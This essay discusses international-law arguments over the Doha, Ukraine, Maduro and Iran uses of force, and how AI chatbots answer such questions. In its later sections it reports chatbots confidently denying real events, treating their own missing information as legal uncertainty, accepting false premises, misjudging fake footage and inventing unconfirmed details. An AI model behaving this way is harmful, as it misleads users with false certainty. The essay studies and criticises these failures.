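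On Tsagourias's view, Hamas committed the armed attack, so Israel could use force against it in self-defence, whatever Qatar had done. To be lawful, the strike would still have to be necessary and proportionate, which Tsagourias's article deliberately does not address. The strike came 23 months after the attack, so Israel would have to show that it was stopping continuing or imminent attacks rather than punishing an old one, and that killing these officials would help stop them. Qatar's mediation is relevant here because ongoing negotiations are evidence that a peaceful alternative existed.

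| Position | What matters about Qatar | Result for the Doha strike |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to a state | Whether it instructed, controlled or adopted Hamas's attack | Unlawful on the public evidence |
| Substantial involvement | How far it took part in the attack | Unlawful on the Court's reading; a weak argument for legality on the broadest one |
| Unwilling or unable | Whether it refused to stop a continuing threat | Disputed; lawful only if hosting and mediating can count as unwillingness, and if the strike was necessary and proportionate |
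| Armed attack by anyone | Whether its mediation offered an alternative to force | Open; lawful only if the strike was necessary and proportionate |

Qatar's case shows why it matters whether a state's silence counts as acceptance of a legal doctrine. Brunnée and Toope list Qatar among the states that took part in the operations against Islamic State in Syria without making an explicit legal claim. If its silence counts, Qatar helped to establish the doctrine that others could later use to defend the bombing of its capital. If not, Israel's defenders have to find support among the much smaller number of states that have explicitly stated their view of the law.

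## When the legality of a use of force is really contested

Lawyers disagree about the unwilling or unable doctrine, so an assistant is right to call it contested. But people also use "contested" for wars that almost every independent lawyer considers illegal, and for strikes whose basic facts nobody outside the government knows. The word can mean at least four things, and an assistant should answer differently for each.

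Sometimes people dispute the facts, as with the changing accounts of the two survivors of the first boat strike. An assistant should name the uncertain fact and explain what the legal result would be under each version. If it says only that experts disagree, the user will think the law is unclear, when the experts may agree on the law and be waiting for the facts.

In other cases lawyers dispute the rule itself, such as how grave an armed attack must be. The assistant then needs to describe the competing readings, say who holds them, and work out whether they lead to different results in this case. Often they lead to the same result. For example, Susan Breau, a British legal expert quoted in The Times of Israel, said of the 2026 strikes on Iran that academics are divided over what an imminent threat is, but that there did not seem to be any evidence of one in this case.

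Lawyers can also agree on the rule and disagree about how it applies. Everyone accepts that force in self-defence must be necessary, but two lawyers given the same facts may differ on whether negotiations had been exhausted. An assistant can work through the test with the user up to the step where lawyers disagree, then say which view most of them hold and why.

Sometimes only the acting government and its allies defend its use of force. Governments nearly always say their wars are lawful, so if that were enough to make legality contested, almost no war would be clearly illegal. An assistant should still report the government's case, because the user may want to know it, but should add that hardly anyone else accepts it.

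### How to weigh legal opinion

To tell these situations apart, an assistant has to judge how widely lawyers and governments hold a view, and how much their opinions count. It can start with the ICJ's Statute, which lists treaties, custom and general principles as the law the Court applies. The Statute treats judgments and the writings of leading scholars "of the various nations" as subsidiary means of working out what that law is. Scholars' articles are therefore evidence about the law but cannot change it, however many there are.

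A court ruling deserves the most weight if it addresses the specific use of force in question, but few rulings do. An assistant has to check that the judges decided whether the use of force was legal, not just whether they could hear the case.

Votes in the General Assembly show how many governments will condemn an act in public. They are evidence of customary law, but governments also vote with their allies. *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, Just Security, 2026) warns against reading diplomatic statements as principled legal analysis, and points out that some states that condemned the strikes on Iran had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine when it began. Western governments were inconsistent in the other direction. On the day the strikes began, Australia and Canada supported them, and the United Kingdom, France and Germany avoided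 calling them unlawful. All five had voted that week for a resolution supporting Ukraine, as *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (Rebecca Hamilton, Just Security, 2026) notes.

A government's statement is better evidence when the government has a reason not to make it. France, Italy and Spain are allies of the United States, so their criticism of the legality of the Iran strikes is more informative than Russia's. The statement also has to be about law. Belgium's foreign minister said that the operation did not comply with international norms but was "justified for global security", so a simple count of supporters would misrepresent Belgium's view of the law. Silence and vague statements are even weaker evidence. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Allies Offer Muted Response After Trump’s Venezuela Raid* (2026), Japan, South Korea, Australia and Thailand avoided condemning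 the capture of Maduro and spoke of diplomacy and stability, which does not endorse any legal theory.

By the same test, a scholar who sometimes finds for a government and sometimes against it tells us more than one whose conclusion we could have predicted. Shany and Cohen report that Michael Schmitt, an American authority on the law of war, was open to the argument that Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025 were lawful, but that he and two colleagues wrote shortly before the 2026 war that a similar justification no longer existed. Ken Watkin, once the senior military lawyer in the Canadian forces, defends the 2026 strikes in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) but calls the Maduro raid "a singular example of State aggression".

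Many specialists have leanings. UKLFI, which describes its work as supporting Israel with legal skills, has published a defence of the Iran strikes. Daniele, Hammouri and colleagues, who took part in a roundtable of "critical legal scholars", discuss the same strikes as aggression. An assistant can mention such affiliations if it does so for both sides, but an affiliation does not refute an argument.

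Watkin's objection is harder to answer because it concerns the whole profession. He thinks international lawyers cling to narrow Cold War readings of self-defence and are more certain than the complexity of the cases allows. If he is right, the number of scholars who hold a view partly reflects a shared habit of mind. An assistant therefore has good reason to explain the majority's arguments as well as report its size, so that users can judge those arguments, but this doesn't justify treating the two camps as equal, since the profession's critics can also publish their arguments and have done so.

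English-language literature is also over-represented in what an assistant is likely to find. Singh (2026) reports that more than 100 experts in the United States, including some at Harvard, Yale and Stanford, signed an open letter about the Iran strikes. Because the signatories all work in one country, they are not a representative sample of world opinion. Searching in other languages helps less than one might expect, because scholars read each other's work. Verfassungsblog's *Warum der erneute Angriff der USA und Israels auf den Iran* (2026), published in German on the day the war began, described the breach as one that could hardly be clearer. Marko Milanovic, a law professor at the University of Reading, put it almost exactly the same way in English.

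This bias is unlikely to explain the criticism of American uses of force, though, since Shany and Cohen found that reactions to the Iran strikes were more critical outside the West than within it. The bias is more worrying when the acting state is an adversary of the West and its lawyers seldom publish in English. In such cases, an assistant should look for the government's own legal documents and for votes that include countries whose scholars it would otherwise miss.

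### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia set out its main legal argument in Vladimir Putin's address of 24 February 2022, which it sent to the Security Council as its report under Article 51. Three days earlier, Russia had recognised Donetsk and Luhansk, two regions of eastern Ukraine partly held by separatists it backed, as independent states. Putin said they had asked for help, which would make the invasion collective self-defence. He also accused Ukraine of genocide there and described NATO's expansion as a threat to Russia's existence.

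Russia's claim that it was defending Donetsk and Luhansk had some basis. Fighting in the two regions had killed about 14,000 people since 2014, and NATO had itself bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to stop atrocities in Kosovo without the Security Council's authorisation. But only a state can ask for collective self-defence, and no UN member other than Russia had formally recognised either region as a state when the invasion began. Even if they had been states, defending them would not have required an advance on Kyiv.

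Ukraine took the genocide allegation to the ICJ. In an interim order of 16 March 2022, the Court said it had seen no evidence to support the allegation, and doubted that the Genocide Convention lets one state use force in another to prevent genocide. It ordered Russia to suspend its operations by 13 votes to 2, with the Russian and Chinese judges dissenting. Two weeks earlier, the General Assembly had deplored Russia's "aggression" by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Only Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria voted with Russia. China and India abstained, but that did not mean they accepted Putin's legal theory.

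The record on Russia's invasion of Ukraine is probably as one-sided as that of any recent war, and an assistant that called the invasion's legality contested would mislead the user. Yet the ICJ has not ruled that the invasion was unlawful. In February 2024 the Court held that it had no jurisdiction over that part of Ukraine's case, because the Genocide Convention does not govern whether a use of force is lawful.

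### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 US forces bombed Venezuela's air defences, fought their way into Maduro's compound in Caracas and flew him and his wife to New York for trial. Venezuela's interior minister said at least 100 people died. Some chatbots at first denied that the raid had happened.

The US government offered little legal argument under international law. Its ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, told the Security Council that the raid was a "law enforcement operation" against an illegitimate president, and he invoked Article 51 in media comments. KEYT reports that the Justice Department, in its memorandum on the raid, reached no definitive conclusion about how international law applied. Anderson (2026), in *The Law of Deposing Nicolás Maduro*, explains that law enforcement is not a sufficient justification by itself, because a state generally needs another state's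 consent to make arrests there, and if it uses military force without that consent, it must still claim self-defence.

Thomas Lee, a law professor and former senior Pentagon lawyer in the first Trump administration, makes a fuller case in *Trump OLC’s Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). He faults the administration for not engaging with international law at all, then offers three arguments that he considers plausible or viable.

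His argument from self-defence starts with the Obama administration's drone strikes on people it accused of helping to attack the United States from countries that were unwilling or unable to arrest them. Lee thinks it is not much of a stretch to apply the same reasoning to a president who backed groups shipping lethal drugs. Anderson says the US government would probably also argue that Tren de Aragua acts as an agent of Maduro's government, which could make its acts legally attributable to Venezuela. But self-defence first requires an armed attack, and on that point Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) raises the same objection that critics made to the boat strikes. Anderson adds that a definition of armed attack wide enough to include drug smuggling might also include tobacco exports, or economic sanctions that keep food and medicine from people, and the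 United States has long rejected the idea that its sanctions are armed attacks.

Lee's second argument is that the United States acted by invitation. It did not recognise Maduro as president, the opposition leader approved of the raid, and the government that took over afterwards reportedly invited US warships to enforce a blockade on oil exports. Lee reads that last invitation as waiving any objection. However, most authorities hold that consent must come from whoever controls the country, and in 1989 the State Department's legal adviser took that view about the invasion of Panama. Lee cites the removal of Haiti's military rulers in 1994 as a precedent for an invitation by an ousted government, but the Security Council had authorised that operation. Two days after the raid on Venezuela, the country's ambassador told the Council that the raid was a flagrant violation of the Charter, which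 is evidence against a waiver.

Finally, Lee points to Venezuela's humanitarian crisis, which includes millions of refugees and UN findings of killings, disappearances and torture. Very few states accept that such a crisis permits force without the approval of the Security Council or a regional organisation. In Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), Tom Dannenbaum and Hamilton name the United Kingdom as the most prominent of these states. They note that even this small group requires an operation to be narrowly tailored to stopping the atrocities. The United States, however, left most of Maduro's government in place.

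Just Security's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries’ Reactions to Operation Absolute Resolve to Capture Maduro* collects what governments said at the Council's emergency meeting. Brazil, Mexico, Chile, Colombia and South Africa condemned the raid, and France said it was contrary to the ban on force. Argentina praised President Trump's decision, Paraguay welcomed Maduro's exit, and Trinidad and Tobago said it supported US efforts against transnational crime. None of these last three governments gives a legal reason in the published excerpts.

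On the legal question, the raid is close to the invasion of Ukraine on the scale, although it was far smaller and many governments reacted more gently. Lee's article shows that a lawyer can construct a defence. An assistant should report that defence as one scholar's argument, which the acting government has not adopted in any detail.

### The strikes on Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a war against Iran that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Opinio Juris, 2026) counts close to nine hundred strikes in the first twelve hours. American officials gave several justifications in the first days. Trump said Iran was going to attack first, while Waltz described 47 years of Iranian hostility as a series of armed attacks.

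The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, gave the most detailed American defence in a 21 April statement, which Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) reproduces. He drops one of the early theories, imminence, saying expressly that the United States does not rely on it.

Rubinstein argues instead that the war was already under way. Iran attacked Israel with missiles and drones in April and October 2024, and Iran and the militias it supports attacked American personnel in Iraq and Syria well over 100 times between 2021 and 2024. The United States joined Israel's defence in June 2025 by bombing Iran's nuclear sites. He considers the ceasefire later that month only a pause for negotiations, since all sides went on preparing to fight. He argues that a state in a continuing conflict need not show before each new operation that an attack is imminent,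 or that force is again necessary and proportionate. He adds that the strikes would be necessary and proportionate anyway.

Several scholars accept the central idea. The law professors Corn and Kittrie (2026) argue that Iran's attacks triggered a right of self-defence that lasts until Iran is no longer willing or able to continue them. Kittrie is also a senior fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank known for its hard line on Iran. Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) makes the argument from imminence that Rubinstein left out. On this view, imminence depends on whether the state has reached its last feasible chance to prevent an attack, rather than on how soon the attack will come. By June 2025 Iran had an estimated 970 pounds of uranium that it could have enriched to weapons grade within days, and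 inspectors could no longer say for certain where it was.

Brian Finucane replied to Rubinstein three days later, in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026). He mainly objects that Rubinstein has confused the law on the conduct of hostilities with the law on resort to force. An armed conflict can begin with the capture of a single soldier, and its existence means that the Geneva Conventions apply, but does not show which side may lawfully attack. Finucane points out that Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict before February 2022, and that nobody would accept this as a defence of the invasion.

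He also disputes the facts. Trump had announced an "Official END" to the June war, and the State Department later listed it among the wars Trump had ended. Rubinstein identifies no Iranian attack on either country after that. Both of Iran's barrages in 2024 followed Israeli attacks, the first on Iranian officials in Damascus. Shortly before the strikes, the Omani mediators said that talks would continue the following week, which makes it hard to argue that force was necessary. On imminence, Dannenbaum and Hamilton observe that even in their public statements, the two governments did not suggest that they were acting at the last moment before an inevitable attack. Marco Rubio had spoken of a danger "in about a year or a year and a half".

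The defenders do not all agree. Watkin thinks the war was a continuation, but he expects most support to go to the view that necessity and proportionality apply throughout a conflict, which Rubinstein denies. He considers the American case weakest on this requirement, because Washington's aims kept changing and regime change is much harder to justify than destroying missiles. Shany and Cohen had regarded Israel's June 2025 operation as part of its continuing self-defence, but they found the 2026 operation harder to defend, given the ceasefires and the damage already done to the nuclear programme. They thought the separate American claim was weaker still.

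Legal opinion on the Iran strikes is therefore heavily against their legality, but not unanimous. Shany and Cohen describe a broad consensus that the strikes were illegal, Common Dreams quotes Milanovic calling them "manifestly illegal", and the 100 experts' letter, reprinted in CPNN's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn*, finds a clear violation of the Charter. But Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (2026) goes too far in declaring that the illegality "is not in dispute", because qualified people dispute it with arguments that can be tested. Governments were more divided than scholars, though mostly about whether to support the war. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, backed the war's aim at once and later called the war inconsistent with international law.

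An assistant could tell a user that most international lawyers who have written about the strikes consider them unlawful, and that the main defence treats them as a continuation of an earlier war. The user can then see that the disagreement is about whether a right of self-defence can survive an eight-month ceasefire and whether the attacker must show necessity again when the ceasefire ends.

### Six models and "the recent attack"

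*Is the recent us Israeli attack illegal according to international law?*, an undated poll by the AI vendor Opper, put that question to six models. Five voted "Maybe" and one voted "Yes". In its summary, Opper describes the five as retreating into legal caution on a contested issue, but their written answers suggest a simpler explanation.

| Model | Vote | Attack that the answer identified | Main reason given |
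|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | Yes | The strikes on Iran from 28 February 2026 | No armed attack, imminent threat or Security Council authorisation |
| GPT-5.4 | Maybe | None; the prompt did not establish who was attacked or where | Missing facts |
| Kimi K2.5 | Maybe | None; the question did not specify an operation | Missing facts |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Maybe | A guess: Israel's strikes on Iran in October 2024, or Gaza | No binding ruling, and interpretations differ |
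| Claude Opus 4.6 | Maybe | None; the question was vague | Contested claims that need formal adjudication |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Maybe | None, with no mention of the gap | No consensus and no authoritative ruling |

None of the five "Maybe" answers mentions the February 2026 strikes. Sonar Pro, the only model to cite search results, gave the date and the target. The others had no event to apply the law to, and most of them presented their own lack of information as uncertainty in the law. Grok 4.1 Fast guessed at two older episodes and concluded that legality was "contested". Claude Opus 4.6 noted that the question was vague, but then discussed prolonged occupation and South Africa's genocide case against Israel, which have little to do with bombing Iran. It called "Maybe" the "most honest and accurate answer". Gemini 3.1 Pro described a fierce debate over "these specific recent events" without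 naming any.

Claude and Gemini also cited the lack of a court ruling as a reason for doubt. By that standard, the answer for the invasion of Ukraine would also be "Maybe".

Sonar Pro's answer was much more useful, but it was overconfident in describing expert analyses as unanimous. It also reported that no search result supported legality. Defences by Corn and Kittrie, by Watkin and in the Duke post all appeared within about two weeks of the first strikes. The poll may have come before some of these, but a handful of search results cannot show that nobody disagrees.

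The vote is a poor measure of how these models handle international law. It records one run by one vendor, which does not state on the results page what information the models had or whether all of them could search. The wording was ambiguous, since a model whose training data ended before "the recent" attack could not tell which attack was meant. The fixed options left such a model little choice but "Maybe", so the written reasons are better evidence than the votes. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 came closest to a good answer without search, because they listed the information they would need. They could have improved their answers by asking which attack the user meant and warning that it might have happened after their training data ended.

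## Answering while the facts are still coming in

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. It has no record of later strikes, so most of the models in Opper's poll could not tell which attack the question was about. To find out, an assistant has to search the web. Answering this way takes several steps, each of which can fail differently.

Because searching costs money and slows the reply, an automated system first decides whether a question needs it. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) explains that the system relies on signals in the prompt and its context, and that AI companies do not disclose exactly how it works. If the system wrongly skips the search, the assistant may rely on its training data and present outdated information as current. In May 2025 ChatGPT told a Finnish broadcaster that Francis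 was the current pope, although he had died in April. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, records that Copilot made the same mistake in a reply that also gave the date of his death.

An assistant that searches may still not find the right page. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,497 errors that six chatbots made on questions about the day's news. In 39% of them, the search found nothing relevant enough. In another 33%, the chatbot found a page on the right topic but with different details, and answered faithfully from that page. For example, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant mariners at 7%, but English-language pages gave 10 to 12%, and the chatbots used the English figure. An assistant could easily make the same mistake about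 a war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026, so it might answer a question about the second war confidently but wrongly from a page about the first.

Choosing between sources is hardest in the first hours, when false material spreads alongside the reporting. After the US raid on Caracas in January 2026, an AI-generated image showed soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro. PolitiFact pointed out that the agents escorting him in authentic images were not wearing fatigues.

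The assistant can then lose track of who said what when it summarises what it found. When a Canadian broadcaster asked how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot presented the White House's explanation as fact, though several economists had refuted it. If an assistant made the same mistake about a strike, it would present a government's claim that it faced an imminent attack as fact, and the whole case for self-defence may depend on that claim.

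### The morning of the Maduro raid

Shortly before 9 am Eastern time on 3 January 2026, hours after US forces seized Maduro, Brian Barrett of Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. He used the free default versions because most people have those. He also asked Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises real-time answers. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes his account at length.

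ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said that Maduro was still in power. It attributed the supposed confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also rejected the premise and told Barrett that such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom Barrett had asked for comment, says in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake.

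Wired described the wrong answers as "expected behavior", because a model's knowledge stops at its cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that Barrett used. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested this explanation by asking ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the step that decides whether to search had failed on 3 January. Perplexity's explanation also suggests a problem with how the system routed the question. A spokesman told Wired that the system had flagged it as "likely fraud", which the Tow Center takes to mean that the system spent less computing power on the question and perhaps answered from stale data.

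One repeat is not enough to establish exactly what went wrong. Marcus got a correct answer only a couple of hours after Barrett's test, and he suspected that OpenAI had already patched the problem. There was also far more coverage by 5 January, which may have made the system more likely to search. Under either explanation, ChatGPT could answer once it searched, without new training data. There were too few attempts to show how often it fails to search when it should.

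Wired and the Tow Center also disagree about who is responsible. Wired advised readers to remember that assistants are likely to be out of date. The Tow Center objects that users cannot see or control what triggers a search, and it calls the failure a "product defect" because the companies advertise live search. The Tow Center has the better argument about responsibility, though Wired's advice is still sensible for anyone who has to use the product.

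The cutoff does not excuse the denial. Training data that ended in September 2024 could not show what did or did not happen in January 2026, and ChatGPT could have told the user so. Gemini made a similar denial in the EBU tests. Asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it replied that they had not been, and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

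Someone who asked ChatGPT that morning whether the raid was legal would probably have been told, wrongly, that there had been no raid. Neither neutrality nor a careful statement of the legal tests would have helped, because both require the assistant to have news of the raid.

### How often assistants get the news right

The EBU and BBC study is one of the largest tests of how assistants explain the news. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

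The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 46% of the answers to "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", compared with 9% for a question about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The EBU thinks assistants struggle with fast-moving stories and with complicated timelines involving several actors. Most questions about a current use of force involve both.

The 45% figure should be read with some care. The testers told each assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, and Gemini often credited the broadcaster without linking to anything it had published. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, three times the rate of any other assistant, which raised the overall figure. The broadcasters also have a stake in how AI companies use their work. Most importantly, the results are old, from when ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o and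 Gemini on 2.5 Flash. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between December 2024 and mid-2025 alone.

Suzgun and colleagues tested newer models in February 2026. Every day for two weeks, they generated multiple-choice questions from that day's articles on six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They put the 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search on. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, and Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also scored above 90%. GPT-5 got 85%, and the older GPT-4o mini got 69%. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what the best assistants can do now.

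For simple facts about the day's news, then, the 2025 accuracy results are out of date. It is less clear how much chatbots' explanations have improved. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options for one day's questions, accuracy across the six chatbots dropped from 87% to about 71%. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported on a study in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok were asked more than 3,100 news questions. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error. That figure does not cover wars, but explaining a war gives a chatbot at least as many chances to get a detail wrong.

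When Suzgun and colleagues turned search off, the chatbots' accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. The chatbots still got 51 to 61% right, when guessing would have given 20%, because much of the day's news continues older stories. This makes a failure to search hard to notice, since an assistant that answers from old data about a long-running conflict will sound well informed and much of what it says will be true.

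The results were also worse in Hindi, at 79%, than in the other five languages, all at around 90%. Part of the gap arose because the Hindi service carries more local stories. But the chatbots also tended to use English pages instead of Hindi reporting, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Local reporters often give the first detailed accounts of a strike, so an assistant that reads only what the English-language press has picked up may miss the facts that matter most for the law, such as who was in the building.

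### False premises

A user who asks whether a strike was legal usually describes it in the question, and the description may be wrong. Suzgun and colleagues tested how models handle such errors by slightly altering the facts in questions about real events. One question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche but described them in words the BBC had used for the nine victims. Four models that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. GPT-5 did worst and accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false premises but chose the right answer only 46% of the time, so detecting an error and finding the right answer seem to be partly separate skills.

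A later test had much better results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers took 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, a neutral one about whether the event had happened and one that assumed it had. In mid-July they put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. On average the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time, and failed less often than the first page of a search engine's results. All six corrected a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

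Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found a similar failure rate, 24%, when they tested ten Western chatbots on pro-China claims. Both tests involved NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (September 2025) reported a NewsGuard finding that chatbots' rate of spreading false claims had doubled in a year, as they gained access to the web and stopped declining questions. The NPR test suggests that searching has since become much more helpful than harmful.

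However, NPR's test was easier in one way than a question about this morning's strike, because NewsGuard's fact-checkers had already investigated all 15 stories and a good search could find a correction. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful, as is normal in the first hours after an attack. Users are also more likely to have the wrong date, target or death toll than to have imagined an entire bombing, which makes their errors closer to the ones that Suzgun and colleagues introduced.

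Like the good answers about the monastery, ChatGPT's denial of the Maduro raid rejected the question's premise and explained where the rumour might have come from, but this time the premise was true. The chatbots in July could draw on reporting that Russia had shelled the monastery, while ChatGPT in January had only failed to find the raid in its own data. An assistant should therefore reject a premise only when it has found evidence against it. If it has found nothing, it should say so, and say when and where it looked.

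### Pictures from the war

People also ask assistants whether a video is real, and the answer can determine whether there is a legal question at all. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts about the conflict by Grok, X's built-in assistant, from 12 to 15 June 2025. Nearly half concerned misinformation and verification. An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport had more than 6.8 million views, and Grok replied 312 times to users who asked about it. Its answers sometimes changed within the same minute. Before other users attached a correction to the post, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok then began citing the correction, and its accuracy improved.

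In another case, Grok said a fake video of collapsing buildings was real, citing CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those outlets had correctly reported on the strikes but had not addressed whether this video was authentic. Grok did better with a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said that it could not verify the claim.

Similar errors occurred in the 2026 war. On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a naval facility linked to the Revolutionary Guard. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) reports that Grok told users the footage came from a 2014 school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, and that photographs of the victims' graves were taken in Jakarta. The strike raises serious questions under the law on the conduct of hostilities, including whether the attackers were aiming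 at the naval facility and what they knew about the school, but a user who believed Grok would have had no reason to ask them. ASL19 selected only examples of errors, so its report does not show how often Grok was right.

Other assistants make such mistakes too. In February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims shortly before publishing its own findings on them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for real footage of Israeli missile defences, and ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated here either.

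OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used a developers' interface rather than the consumer products, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google also said its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Full Fact's articles were online by then, and several of the models Full Fact tested had also corrected themselves once they could cite those articles. Much the same happened with Grok and the airport video. An assistant is least reliable about a picture that nobody has checked yet, so it should not base a legal conclusion on one.

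### What a good answer does

These failures suggest that an assistant asked about a strike that happened today should search before it says anything about the facts, even if the conflict is familiar. If it cannot search, it should give the date its information ends and ask the user what has been reported. It can then explain the relevant legal test and apply it to the user's description, as long as it says that the description is unconfirmed.

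An assistant should date its findings, and often include the time. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed in the EBU study that assistants combine articles published at different times into a single misleading story. In a legal answer, that can reverse the order of attack and response, and so misidentify who was acting in self-defence. Writing "as of 9 am on 3 January" also lets a user who rereads or forwards the answer a week later see how old its facts are.

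The assistant also needs to separate what is confirmed from what each party claims. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) gives an example in which Perplexity, asked why Ukraine cannot join NATO, set out claims from opposing sides of the war without making clear whose they were. A fact is reasonably safe if independent reporters have established it, or if a government admits it even though it damages that government's case. A government's account of why it attacked shows only how it justifies the attack, so an assistant should report it as a justification and not as proof of what the other side was planning.

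Dates and attribution also help when a politician's account is in dispute. On 30 March 2026, Rubio said that American aims in the Iran war were the same as those Trump had set out on 28 February. Whether the aims had changed is relevant to whether the force was necessary. QOSHE's *4 AI chatbots tried to fact-check Rubio on Iran. They couldn’t agree* (2026) reports that Grok, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT gave four different answers. Before offering any judgement about consistency, an assistant could have set the aims stated on each date side by side, so that the user could see what had been added or dropped.

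A good answer then names the fact on which the legal result depends. There may be dozens of unknowns in the early hours, and listing them all doesn't help much. For the second strike on the boat survivors, the main unknown was whether the two men were out of the fight. For a raid on another country's capital, it may be whether the host government consented. The assistant should give the result under each version of that fact and say what evidence would settle it, such as a letter to the Security Council or a statement from the host, so the user knows what to look for in the next day's news.

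These qualifications belong near the top, and if the central fact is unconfirmed, the assistant should say so in the first or second sentence. When NPR's researchers asked about a false report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France, Meta AI repeated the story and attributed it to a French magazine that had never published it. It didn't mention that it could find no official confirmation until the sixth paragraph, by which point many users will have stopped reading.

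Assistants may find this difficult partly because of how developers build them. The EBU cites OpenAI research which found that training and evaluation reward a model for guessing over admitting uncertainty, since a guess sometimes earns a mark and "I don't know" never does. The assistants in the EBU study declined only 0.5% of the questions, and the journalists often complained of a confident tone. Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war* (2026) found in March 2026 that ChatGPT and Gemini also filled gaps in the reporting with unconfirmed details, such as which air defence systems the strikes had destroyed, while Claude more often separated confirmed facts from speculation. This was one journalist's judgement of seven prompts, so it is weak evidence for ranking the three. All three also rejected a fictitious "Geneva Accord", but the prompt had suggested that it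 might not exist.

An assistant can be too cautious. If both governments say a strike took place and reporters have filmed the site, an assistant that keeps writing "alleged strike" misstates the evidence as badly as one that invents a detail. The EBU's toolkit calls for the level of certainty that the evidence warrants, which will sometimes be high within an hour.

### A death toll that changes

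Casualty figures are a good test of these rules because they nearly always change. In the EBU study, "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" was among the questions assistants handled worst, and 47% of answers had significant problems even without counting sourcing. Several assistants repeated an early US Geological Survey figure of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, which came from a forecasting model run just after the earthquake rather than a count of bodies. Perplexity added that the figures were not officially confirmed, but this still suggested a count awaiting confirmation. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE proposed saying that the agency's model gave a 35% probability of a toll in that range. This wording is better because it tells the user who produced the number, how, and how far to rely on it.

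When the question is about a strike, the assistant also has to work out what the reported civilian death toll means for the strike's legality. Suppose one country bombs a building in another's capital and says it hit a command post. The bombed country's health ministry announces 60 civilian deaths that evening, and the figure later changes twice.

| When | What the assistant can report | What it means for the law |
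|---|---|---|
| First evening | The ministry says 60 civilians died; the attacker says it hit a command post; no independent source has confirmed either claim | The toll does not decide whether the attacker could use force at all. Whether this attack was lawful depends on what was in the building and what the attacker knew, and both are unknown |
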